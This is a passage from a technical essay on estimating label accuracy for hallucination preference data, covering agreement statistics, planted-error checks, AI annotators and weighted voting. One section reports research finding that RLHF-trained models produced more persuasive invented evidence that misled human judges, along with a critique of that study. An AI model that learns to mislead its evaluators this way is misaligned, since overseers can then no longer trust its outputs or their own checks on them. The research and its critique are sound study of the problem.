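$$P_o = p^2 + (1-p)^2 \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2P_o - 1}}{2}$$

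For 69% agreement, $p$ is about 81%. The equation has a second solution, 19%, because labellers who are nearly always wrong agree with each other as often as those who are nearly always right. Sampling error in the agreement rate also makes the estimate of $p$ uncertain, so 69% agreement on 100 pairs is compatible with an accuracy from 72% to 87%.

But some pairs are harder than others. If 38% are so clear that every labeller gets them right, and labellers guess at random on the other 62%, two labellers will agree on all of the clear pairs and half of the difficult ones. Agreement is again 69% (0.38 + 0.31), but accuracy is also 69%, well short of 81%. If the difficult pairs are true ties, the labels are correct for every pair that has a better output, and only the labels for ties are meaningless.

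More generally, if accuracy varies between pairs with an average of $\bar p$ and a variance of $v$, expected agreement is

$$\bar p^2 + (1-\bar p)^2 + 2v$$

At the same average accuracy, labellers agree more often when pairs vary in difficulty. So if labellers are equally good and err independently on each pair, 69% agreement implies an average accuracy of at most 81%.

More labels on the same pairs can show which description is closer to the truth, but a third label isn't enough. Three people choosing between two outputs either all agree or split two to one, and the average agreement between two of them already determines how often each happens. At 69%, all three agree on 53.5% of pairs under both assumptions. Differences appear from the fourth label onwards:

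| Labels per pair | Outcome | Every pair equally hard | 38% clear, 62% coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | All agree | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| 4 | All agree | 43% | 46% |
| 4 | Split 2–2 | 14% | 23% |
| 7 | All agree | 23% | 39% |
| 7 | Split 4–3 | 13% | 34% |

Seven labels on each of 50 pairs would usually be enough to tell whether all pairs are equally hard or labellers are only guessing on most of them. About 6 or 7 pairs should split 4–3 in the first case and about 17 in the second. Real collections will fall somewhere between, and the number of 4–3 splits then gives a rough idea of how many pairs labellers can only guess on.

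In OpenAI's summarisation project, labellers agreed 72% of the time both with each other and with the researchers, but the majority choice of three labellers matched the researchers 77% of the time. If everyone had been equally accurate on every pair, the majority should have matched about 78% of the time. If 44% of pairs had been clear to everyone and people had guessed on the rest, the figure should have stayed at 72%. The actual figure is much closer to 78%, so most of the pairs probably contained a difference that labellers could detect, though not reliably.

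Workers also disagreed on some of its comparisons because they were judging overall quality. In one, four workers chose a summary that covered more of the post but misstated the writer's worries about shopping for a wedding dress, while three chose a summary that was entirely accurate but left out most of what mattered. If they had been asked which summary contained fewer false statements, the accurate one would have been the clear choice.

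All of these calculations fail if labellers make the same errors. If 81% of people again make the same choice on each pair, but that choice is wrong on 30% of pairs because the worse output sounds more confident, accuracy drops from 81% to 62%. Agreement is still 69%, and the pattern of splits among four or seven labels doesn't change. In an extreme case, labellers who always pick the longer output without reading either one would agree on every pair and have a kappa of 1. Zhang and Mille's carefully selected workers, who agreed with each other but hardly at all with experts, may have had a milder form of this problem.

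Such errors show up only on known-answer items, which are pairs whose correct label the developer has established in advance. On 100 representative items, labellers would get about 81 right if all pairs were equally hard, 69 if they were guessing on most pairs, and 62 if they shared the preference for confident wording. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports both kinds of check for labels on single outputs. All three annotators agreed 81% of the time, and their labels matched those of a more expert team 91% of the time on average. The expert team's labels could also be wrong, but the two figures together are far more informative than the 81% alone.

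### Published levels of agreement

Agreement of 69% is normal for general preferences, although one of the most quoted figures for comparison is often misquoted. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63% agreement between its researchers and its crowdworkers. Later papers, including Wang and colleagues' paper on diffusion reward models, often give this as agreement among the annotators themselves. The Anthropic team hadn't selected workers for agreement and described the result as poor.

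*Safe RLHF* (2023) asked crowdworkers about the same kind of responses in two ways. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed on 69.0% of pairs for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety. When a single question covered both, they agreed on 61.7%. LLaVA-RLHF's label also combined two criteria, so separate questions might have raised its 69% agreement. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs, which is higher than most reported figures.

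Labellers can reach high agreement on pairwise comparisons. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three labellers compared two lines of reasoning for each of 100 items and could also mark two kinds of tie. All three gave the same label to 70 items, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was 0.71. The labellers followed a written protocol with four criteria, which left less room for personal taste.

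Agreement on hallucination can be higher still. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026), one annotator labelled 900 answers that three small language models had given to factual questions, and another independently labelled 300 of them. The two agreed on 271 of the 300 (90.3%), with a kappa of 0.81 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.88, calculated by resampling whole questions).

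| Work | Judgement | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF* | Better response, one combined question | 61.7% | 0.23* |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | More helpful and honest response (workers against researchers) | about 63% | 0.26* |
| LLaVA-RLHF | Fewer hallucinations, or more helpful | 69% | 0.38* |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Better summary | 72% | 0.44* |
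| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Better response (screened labellers) | 72.6% | 0.45* |
| Valjakka and colleagues | Whether one answer contains a false claim | 90.3% | 0.81 |

*Calculated here from raw agreement, assuming two equally common labels and no ties.

Valjakka and colleagues' annotators had a much easier task than the LLaVA-RLHF labellers, so this table doesn't show that those labellers were careless. The annotators judged one answer at a time, usually against a short reference answer that settled the main point, and they could search for any detail it didn't settle. Written rules covered borderline cases. For a question about the capital of France, "Paris, founded in 1887" counts as a hallucination because the date is false, but a true addition or "I am not sure" does not. Even with this help, agreement fell to 86% (a kappa of 0.69) on questions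 designed to attract common misconceptions, though that figure is uncertain because it is based on only 99 answers.

Comparing two outputs also requires finer distinctions than a yes-or-no label provides. About 45% of the 900 answers contained a hallucination. At that rate, about half of random pairs would have a hallucination in both answers or in neither, so yes-or-no labels couldn't rank the two answers. To say which of two flawed descriptions is worse, labellers must find every error in both, and missing one can reverse the result. Valjakka and colleagues caution that their agreement rate doesn't mean their labels are free of errors.

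Some of the disagreement in general preference data comes from how people weigh the qualities of a response, more than from what they notice in it. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), seven people compared 23 pairs of responses, nearly all chosen because AI judges had disagreed about them. The seven people agreed 62.1% of the time on which response was better overall, but 92.3% of the time on single attributes, such as which was more specific. That supports asking about hallucination separately, but the wording of the question may matter. When two AI judges preferred different responses, they still agreed 89% of the time on which had the higher rate of hallucination, but only 64% of the time on which was more factually accurate. These two questions sound almost the same, so a developer should test the exact wording before assuming that agreement will be high.

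### Labellers who contradict themselves

A labeller may choose a different output when shown the same pair again. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot responses to their own past questions, then repeated some of the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They repeated 74% of the choices they had first rated "much better" and 59% of those they had rated "slightly better". With only 75 repeated comparisons, the overall figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

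If one output really does contain fewer hallucinations, a labeller who chooses opposite outputs on the two occasions must be wrong at least once. If each person's choice on a pair is like a random draw with fixed odds, two labellers will on average agree with each other no more often than they agree with their own earlier choices. Given the 68% figure, disagreement between labellers may partly reflect individuals who would change their own answers. But those ten people were judging what they personally liked, and labellers checking a photograph may be more consistent.

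Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for contradictions in two existing collections of ratings. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot responses, one person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions to the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and the chatbot's offer of help. In 20% of the 683 cases where someone had rated nearly identical material twice, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, scores differed by that much in 36% of 673 cases. The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem, because four of the seven pairs of requests behind it differed in meaning and should have received different scores. On the three pairs that meant the same thing, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

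The researchers argue that many such answers don't express a settled preference, though they accept that people probably have stable views when one response is clearly better. Their argument is weaker for hallucination labels, because the labeller is reporting what a text contains. A contradiction there more likely means that the labeller missed something or that the two outputs were too close to tell apart.

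Developers can measure self-agreement with little extra labelling by repeating some pairs during normal work. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a study that did this, in which eight people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Each person saw three pairs a second time, with the responses on opposite sides and at least 12 other items in between. Each also saw two pairs of identical responses as an attention check. Swapping the sides reveals anyone who always clicks on the left, because they will contradict every earlier choice instead of appearing perfectly consistent.

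A gap of twelve items may not be long enough for a labeller to forget a memorable photograph, so it is safer to wait several days before repeating an item. Twenty repeats per person are plenty for estimating average self-agreement across 28 labellers, but for one labeller with 70% self-agreement they leave a margin of error of 20 points. The busiest labeller, whose errors affect the most data, could do 200 repeats, which would reduce the margin to about 6 points.

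Comparing people's agreement with themselves to their agreement with each other helps to find the cause of low agreement. In the similarity study, people gave exactly the same rating for meaning in 19 of 24 repeats and never moved by more than one point, but alpha between different people was only 0.33. People seem to have had fairly stable but different ideas of what "similar in meaning" meant. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) found a smaller gap over a much longer interval. Six people who rated images again after five months had a correlation of 0.79 with their own earlier ratings, compared with 0.67 between different people.

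Suppose labellers agree with their own earlier labels 90% of the time but with each other only 69% of the time. If random slips were the only cause of disagreement, both figures would be 90%, so most of the disagreement must come from stable differences between labellers, such as one counting a hedged guess as an error and another ignoring it. Clearer instructions could fix that. If self-agreement is also about 69%, rewriting the instructions is unlikely to help much, and the developer should look for rushed work or pairs that are too hard to judge. High self-agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct, because a labeller who is fooled by confident wording every time will still be perfectly consistent.

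## Checking labels against known answers

Labellers who share a mistake agree with each other and with their own earlier choices, so the developer can detect the mistake only on pairs whose correct label is already known. The developer can get such pairs by having careful people check natural outputs claim by claim. Planting an error in one of two otherwise similar outputs is cheaper, and whoever plants the error knows exactly where it is. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) uses planted errors in its benchmark because natural hallucinations are fairly infrequent, appear unpredictably, vary between models and cost a lot to annotate.

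### Planting errors in one of two outputs

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, made 100 pairs of answers to test AI annotators, which are models prompted to choose the better of two outputs. They drew 100 prompts at random from LongFact, a collection of questions that call for long factual answers, and had GPT-4o mini write two answers to each, most about five sentences long. They set the temperature to 0.1 so that the two answers would be similar in style and quality but seldom identical. They then changed one to three facts in one answer, such as a name, a number or a date, and tried to keep the style the same. If they noticed an obvious error in the other answer, they corrected it.

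One pair from Findeis and colleagues describes the Leaning Tower of Pisa. The worse answer gives the tower nine storeys and mentions sabotage as a possible cause of the lean, while the better answer correctly gives it eight storeys. But the better answer also says the last bell was installed in 1377, although the tower's largest bell dates from the 1650s. Findeis and colleagues claim only that the better answer is likely to be more accurate, and here it probably still is. In a pair with a single planted error, a mistake like this in the better answer could make the two equally bad, and the "known" label would then be wrong.

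Three non-expert labellers judged all 100 pairs. They called a tie 18% of the time and chose the sounder answer in 76.8% of their other judgements. Leaving out the ties overstates their accuracy, because every pair was supposed to have a better answer. If a tie earns half a point, the average for guessing, their score is 72% (0.82 × 76.8 + 0.18 × 50). If a tie counts as a missed error, their score is 63%. With 100 pairs, the 76.8% has a margin of error of 5 to 9 points, depending on how often the three labellers made the same mistakes.

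For descriptions of photographs, a developer could adapt the method as follows:

1. Generate two descriptions of the same photograph with the model whose outputs the labellers will compare.
2. Check every claim in both descriptions against the photograph and correct the false ones.
3. Choose one description at random and change one to three of its claims. The changes should resemble the model's usual errors, such as wrong objects, positions or numbers.
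4. Reread the altered description for contradictions. If "three cyclists" becomes "four cyclists" but a later sentence mentions "all three", labellers can find the error without looking at the photograph.
5. Ask someone who doesn't know about the changes to list every false statement, with no time limit, and correct any that nobody planted.

If the person in the last step misses the planted error, the developer should point it out and keep the pair as long as that person agrees the statement is false. Discarding every error that a careful reader misses would leave only errors that are easy to spot.

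Both outputs in a pair should come from the same model, because a difference in style could distort human labellers' scores. It may have done so for AI annotators in another experiment by Findeis and colleagues, which paired correct programs from an existing collection with faulty ones by GPT-4. Without tools, the annotators chose the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The researchers suspect that the annotators preferred code that resembled their own.

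### What planted errors miss

*Mycelium* (2026), a study of many hallucination benchmarks, warns that good performance on planted errors doesn't necessarily carry over to natural ones. One reason is that natural errors can be more plausible. A model may add a kettle to a description of a kitchen because kitchens usually have one, and a hurried labeller may accept it for the same reason. A person planting errors may choose something less likely, which is easier to notice.

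Comparing the two outputs can also reveal a planted error. If both answers contained the same date and the developer changed it in one, the labeller sees two different dates and knows what to look up. A natural error often concerns something that the other output never mentions, so the comparison doesn't draw attention to it.

Natural outputs can also contain several errors that affect each other, as *OptArgus* (2026) notes about models that turn written problems into mathematical ones. If only one output in a pair contains errors, the labeller can stop at the first error, but this doesn't work for natural pairs in which both outputs are wrong. Planting two errors in one output and one in the other brings the test closer to the real task.

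Some evidence suggests that planted errors are still useful. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a model to detect false statements in scientific peer reviews, using only planted errors. When tested on 1,161 real reviews in which people had found 20 genuine hallucinations, the model caught all 20. But its false alarm rate was 22%, because the planted errors hadn't taught it what a normal review looks like. That is about 250 false alarms, so only about one flag in 14 was right.

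*Mycelium* also describes a compromise in which the developer makes the model more likely to produce errors of its own, instead of writing errors for it. One existing dataset does this by withholding the text a model needs to answer a question. For photographs, the developer could give the model a blurred copy and show labellers the sharp original. Somebody would still have to find the errors.

The most direct check is to compare labellers' accuracy on planted pairs with their accuracy on a smaller set of carefully checked natural pairs. If they get 85% of the planted pairs right but only 65% of the natural ones, the planted pairs are too easy and the developer shouldn't report 85% as the accuracy of the labels.

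### Errors in confident text

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides errors from crowdworkers. They had five models write a total of 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Some prompts included a hidden instruction to write cautiously and uncertainly, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Others told the model to write authoritatively and persuasively, to use simple words or to use complex language. The rest had no instruction about style. Ratings by a separate group of workers confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone.

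Crowdworkers from Prolific marked each output for seven kinds of error, including factual errors. Since the instructions might also have changed how many errors the models made, the researchers checked 300 outputs for each kind of error and treated their own labels as an estimate of the truth. The table shows the share of outputs that each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
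|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers given no special instruction caught at most about a fifth of the outputs with factual errors, even assuming that every output they marked contained one. Among the authoritative outputs, they caught under a tenth of those with errors. They marked three times as many cautious outputs as authoritative ones, although the researchers found about half as many errors in the cautious ones.

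The same thing happened with errors that workers could find by checking the output against the prompt, such as a summary that misstates its article. Among authoritative outputs, crowdworkers marked 2.6% as inconsistent with the prompt and the researchers marked 19.3%, even though the crowdworkers had the source on the screen.

The overall shortfall is too large to be chance, but the size of tone's effect is less certain. The 300 outputs were divided among five instructions, leaving at most about 60 for each, so the researchers' figures of 20.3% and 24.6% probably differ by only two outputs. The researchers could also see the tone of the outputs they checked, and they accept that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. However, crowdworkers marked fewer errors in outputs that other workers had rated as more assertive, whether or not the model had been given an instruction about tone.

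These workers would have passed the usual filters. For the paper's first experiment, Hosking and colleagues recruited native English speakers with a 100% approval rating. As an attention check, they sometimes paired a normal response with one written for a different prompt. Workers rated the misplaced response lower more than 97% of the time, but they could do this without checking any facts. They also marked the misplaced responses as containing more factual errors, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. A bad general impression apparently led them to report more errors, and a confident tone may have led them to report fewer.

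Lack of time is a likely cause of the missed errors. The instructions asked workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for each pair of outputs, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two outputs. The hourly pay was good by crowdwork standards, but workers earned it by working too fast to do the task properly. Combining the labels may also have hidden some errors. In the first experiment, the researchers took the most common of four answers, which discarded any error that only one worker noticed.

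Measuring agreement between labellers did not reveal the problem in that first experiment. Gwet's AC1 for factual errors was 0.64, which the researchers call good, but AC1 can be high simply because labellers choose the same answer for most items.

A developer can measure how tone affects labellers' accuracy by planting errors. The developer puts the same false statement into two versions of a description, one confident and one hedged, and shows each version to different labellers. If labellers choose correctly 80% of the time with the hedged version and 65% with the confident one, about 135 labels on each version would usually be enough to detect the difference.

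### When the model learns what people approve of

Labellers' accuracy can also change during a project, because the model they are judging changes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured people's error rates before and after the models were trained with reinforcement learning. One model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. For the story questions, the researchers used one reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general chat preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing two simple tests.

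The 35 freelancers who judged the story answers had three minutes for each and earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Reinforcement learning made people approve of 6% to 14% more of the outputs, but barely made the outputs more correct.

| Task and reward | People's error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
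|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Guessing between two answers gives an error rate of 50%, so the freelancers were only slightly better than guessing on the original model's story answers, and worse than guessing after the model was trained with the task-specific reward. They could consult the story, but they had three minutes, and the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly a quarter of an hour to read. They therefore had to rely largely on the model's argument. After training, the model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing.

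In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that explanation. They found that the training code cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer to 86–88% of the questions. The reward models received none of the story. Under these conditions a model can learn to be persuasive but not to be right. When they repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

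The replication covers only one of the three settings, and it didn't repeat the human evaluation. When Chandna and colleagues gave the newer model the shortened stories, it learned very little and didn't reproduce the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy, so the choice of model matters as well. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information deliberately, since people can't check long documents either. But the original paper presents its training as standard practice and doesn't mention shortening the stories, so its results are weak evidence about how often ordinary training makes models misleading.

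Even if the criticism is right, people still accepted about two thirds of the trained model's wrong answers to story questions. Labellers who were 80% accurate on one version of a model may therefore be less accurate on the next, so a developer needs new known-answer pairs for each version.

### People and AI annotators on the same outputs

Findeis and colleagues also gave their 100 pairs to AI annotators based on GPT-4o. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o only had to choose the better text. With a longer prompt from the ArenaHard benchmark, it received detailed instructions and had to write its own answer first. The researchers also built a system that splits each answer into separate facts, searches the web for each one, marks it as true or false, and uses the results to choose an answer.

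| Annotator | Chose the sounder answer |
|---|---|
| Three people, leaving out ties | 76.8% |
| Three people, counting a tie as half | 72% |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% |
| GPT-4o, longer prompt | 78% |
| Search system, falling back on the simple prompt | 81% |
| Search system, falling back on the longer prompt | 80% |

The last two rows describe nearly the same system, because the researchers reused the same search runs for both and the system used the fallback for only about 2% of pairs. It scored about 80% in both rows. Its lead was 18 points over one prompt without search and only 2 points over the other because the better prompt did almost as well on its own. Giving GPT-4o access to search without the step-by-step procedure brought no noticeable improvement.

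The AI annotators couldn't call a tie, so the fairest human figure for comparison is 72%. An advantage of 6 to 9 points on 100 pairs isn't conclusive. The labellers may also have weighed more than accuracy, since the paper describes their labels as preferences. The search procedure is based on one by Wei and colleagues (2024), whose system also sometimes outperformed non-expert annotators, according to Findeis and colleagues. These results fit with the finding that GPT-4 matched experts better than selected crowdworkers did on short summaries.

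GPT-4o is now an old model, and the gap is wider in a more recent comparison. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) studied chatbots' answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. The first annotators were medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers, who were better qualified than typical crowdworkers. GPT-5 then checked the same answers, one short section at a time. General practitioners and fact-checkers, hired separately through Prolific, judged 834 sections, mostly those where the first annotators disagreed with each other or with GPT-5.

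| Annotator | Errors found, as judged by doctors | Errors found, as judged by fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| One first annotator | 21% | 20% |
| GPT-5, the run used to select sections | 71% | 80% |
| GPT-5, new runs | 67% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59% | 65% |

Doctors upheld 90% of GPT-5's reports of errors and 87% of the first annotators', but the first annotators missed about four errors in five. The medical professionals among them found fewer errors than the students and AI researchers, who had to consult at least one source. The medical professionals may have relied on what they already knew.

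The comparison favours GPT-5, because its reports were used to help choose which sections to show the doctors and fact-checkers. They also read the comments from GPT-5 and the first annotators before making a final decision, and in 8% of cases the comments led a doctor to change "no error" to "error". But Gemini, whose reports were not used to choose the sections, still found about three times as many errors as a first annotator.

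If Cecil and Freedman had trusted the first annotators, they would have reached the opposite conclusion. Those annotators unanimously marked an error in only six sections. GPT-5 found five of the six, but only 2% of the errors it reported counted as correct when measured against the unanimous labels. A developer who tests an AI annotator against ordinary human labels could reject it for finding errors that people had missed.

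AI annotators also do well when a source determines the answer. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash agreed with one person on 90% of 102 claims and with another on 95% of 101. The two people agreed with each other on 88% of 49 claims. Gemini therefore agreed with each person about as often as they agreed with each other, but the samples differ, so this doesn't show that Gemini was more accurate than either person.

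### What AI annotators get wrong

AI annotators can label too many claims unsupported. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) had two people check 300 claims that an automatic system had already judged. Among the claims they labelled the same way, the two people confirmed 97% of the system's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly.

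False alarms like these can reverse a preference label. Suppose an automatic checker counts three unsupported claims in one answer and two in another, and about a third of its "unsupported" verdicts are wrong. If one of the three verdicts against the first answer is wrong, the answers are tied, and if two are wrong, the first answer is better. Long answers about obscure subjects will be affected most, because they contain many true claims that a search may fail to confirm.

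Errors in the main point of an answer are also harder for AI annotators to judge. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected 1,913 claims from models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators labelled each claim. Six models then judged whether each claim was supported, refuted or impossible to settle, given text from the web page the annotators had used. Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 77% of the supplementary claims but only 67% of those that directly answered the question. GPT-5.1 scored 75% and 71%, a difference that could be due to chance.

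The models needed evidence to do even this well. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives the three verdicts equal weight, GPT-5.1 scored 0.55 from memory and 0.77 with the decisive passage, while Sonnet 5 scored 0.60 and 0.75. When they had to find the passage among up to ten pages, both scored about 0.70. Newer models will probably do better, but it would still be a mistake to have one judge facts from memory when it could search.

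Another weakness of smaller models is that they can treat the answer around a claim as evidence for the claim. Niwa and colleagues found this tendency in four open models when they showed them the whole answer. The share of claims that one model called supported rose from 54% to 93%, although it was told to judge only the claim. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 were much less affected. A developer who uses a small model to save money should show it one claim at a time, with any missing names filled in.

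AI annotators also miss errors that people find. In Cecil and Freedman's study, doctors found an error in 21% of the sections they judged where GPT-5 had found none, and found no error in 7% where GPT-5 had reported one. Cecil and Freedman also examined 59 sections of another medical dataset in which the original annotators had reported an error and GPT-5 hadn't. Doctors upheld the report in 32. Cecil and Freedman therefore recommend using AI annotators alongside people.

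### Choosing who labels which claims

The best choice of labeller depends mainly on how people would check the claim. The following is a reasonable starting point:

| What decides the label | Who labels most pairs | What people still need to check |
|---|---|---|
| A photograph | Crowdworkers who have passed a test | Known-answer pairs, including confident falsehoods |
| A text supplied with the prompt | AI annotator | A sample of both "supported" and "unsupported" verdicts |
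| Facts that a search can settle | AI annotator with search | "Unsupported" verdicts that decide a label, and direct answers to the question |
| Professional knowledge | Specialists, with an AI annotator suggesting possible errors | Sections where specialists disagree, and some where nobody reported an error |

None of the comparisons above between people and AI annotators used photographs, so the case for crowdworkers in the first row rests on a lack of evidence about AI annotators. A developer can test one cheaply by giving it the same planted pairs as the labellers. If it does better than they do on both the planted pairs and a set of natural ones, there is little reason to pay people for most of the labels.

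Careful human checking of long factual answers is too expensive to do at scale. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three professional labels with evidence. Their answers averaged 11.3 claims, so checking both answers in a pair at that rate would cost about $170. LLaVA-RLHF's labels cost 30 to 50 cents per pair. A crowdworker paid 50 cents to compare two such long answers can't be checking them in the same way.

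Specialists are even more expensive, and their labels aren't definitive either. Cecil and Freedman paid general practitioners $130 an hour. Two doctors who judged the same section agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. Doctors said they needed to do more research in 12% of cases. It therefore makes sense to save specialists for sections where somebody has already reported a possible error, and to have two of them judge the most important ones.

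When an AI annotator does most of the labelling, people need to check samples of both the claims it reports as false and the claims it doesn't, because checking only the first group can't show how many errors it missed. Suppose the annotator judges 10,000 claims and reports 2,000 as false. People check a sample of the 2,000 and confirm 90%, which suggests 1,800 real errors. They also check a sample of the other 8,000 and find that 5% are false, which suggests 400 missed errors. By these estimates, the annotator found 1,800 of 2,200 errors, or 82%.

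The calculation depends on how many errors the checkers notice. If they notice only one in five, like Cecil and Freedman's first annotators, they will find errors in 1% of the unreported claims instead of 5%, and the annotator will seem to have found 96% of all errors. Planting errors among the claims gives an estimate of how many the checkers miss. If they find 60% of the planted errors and report that 3% of the other claims are false, the true share is probably about 5%, provided the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones.

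An AI annotator's own answers shouldn't help decide whether it was right. They did in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), which compared two AI models' answers with the labels in existing datasets. Two of the researchers made their own labels and discussed them alongside the datasets' labels and the models' answers. If they couldn't agree, they used the majority of five labels, two of which came from the models being tested. In those cases, an answer that both models gave needed only one more vote to be counted as right.

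A few hundred claims are enough for a useful check. With 300 unreported claims and an error rate of 5%, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, so the number of missed errors in the example is probably between 200 and 600. Adding 100 reported claims brings the total to 400. At $7.50 each, the 400 claims would cost $3,000, the lower of the two figures Sun and colleagues give for all 10,000 of LLaVA-RLHF's labels.

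## Repeating, combining and monitoring labels

A developer collecting 10,000 labels can get one label on each of 10,000 pairs or three on each of 3,333. Three labels per pair allow a majority vote, which corrects some mistakes, but the dataset has a third as many pairs.

### One label or three

Suppose labellers are right 81% of the time, the figure that LLaVA-RLHF's 69% agreement implies if all pairs are equally hard and errors are independent. A majority of three is right when all three labellers are right or exactly two are:

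$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.81^3 + 3 \times 0.81^2 \times 0.19 \approx 0.905$$

Labelling each pair once gives about 1,900 wrong labels among 10,000, and labelling each pair three times gives about 315 among 3,333. Labelling three times suits a validation set, where wrong labels distort the measured accuracy of the reward model. For training, single labels are usually better if errors are random, because right labels on similar pairs offset the wrong ones. Right labels outnumber wrong ones by 6,200 with single labelling and by only 2,700 with triple labelling.

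The gain from voting depends on why labellers disagree. All three situations in this table produce 69% agreement:

| Situation | Accuracy of one label | Accuracy of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair equally hard, independent errors | 81% | 90.5% |
| 38% of pairs clear, 62% coin tosses | 69% | 69% |
| Confident wording misleads most people on 30% of pairs | 62% | 66% |

Voting doesn't help on the coin-toss pairs, because three guesses are no more accurate than one. In the last situation, voting raises accuracy on the ordinary pairs but lowers it from 19% to 9% on the misleading ones. Overall accuracy can't rise above 70%, however many people vote.

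A common compromise is to collect two labels and add a third only where they disagree. This gives the same majority label as collecting three for every pair, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. The first two labels disagree on about 31% of pairs, so 10,000 labels cover about 4,330 pairs instead of 3,333.

Even so, the third label is often poor value. When the first two labels disagree, they cancel out, so the result is only as accurate as the third label alone, and the same money would buy an equally accurate label on a new pair. Split pairs are likely to be harder than average. If 5,000 pairs get two labels each and the developer drops the split ones, about 3,460 pairs remain, with roughly 180 errors. Dropping them leaves more pairs and fewer errors than using three labels each, but removes many of the subtle hallucinations that the reward model needs to learn. If those pairs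 matter, the third label should come from a specialist or a labeller with a better record.

Label accuracy can also improve without repetition. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that accuracy depends on labellers' ability and on how much the outputs differ in quality. In its worked example, doubling either one raises accuracy from about 67.5% to 78%.

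Extra votes are also poor value when the question is broad, because they partly reflect raters' opinions. In *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (Levy, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), two raters agreed 88% of the time on whether a question an AI agent might ask addressed a need the user hadn't stated, but only 68% of the time on which of two questions was better.

### Giving better labellers more weight

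Majority voting, which *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes as standard, counts careful and careless labellers equally. The Dawid-Skene method, published in 1979, instead estimates each labeller's accuracy from the labels alone, as MACE does. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Guess the correct answer for every pair by majority vote.
2. Estimate each labeller's accuracy by comparing their answers with those guesses.
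3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving a labeller with accuracy $p$ a weight of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

For example, Ana, Ben and Cleo label the same 100 pairs. Ana is right 95% of the time and the other two are right 70% of the time, but the developer doesn't know this. If their errors are independent, all three will typically agree on 47 pairs, Ana will disagree with both of the others on 11, and Ben and Cleo will each do so on 21.

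| Pass | Ana's estimated accuracy | Ben's and Cleo's | Chance that Ana is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 79% | 36% |
| 2 | 88% | 75% | 46% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Final | 95% | 70% | 78% |

The first pass overrates Ben and Cleo because their own votes help to form the majority. Once the estimates settle, Ana's weight is 2.94 and Ben's and Cleo's are 0.85 each, so her vote outweighs theirs combined. Accuracy rises from 89% with majority voting to 95% with these weights.

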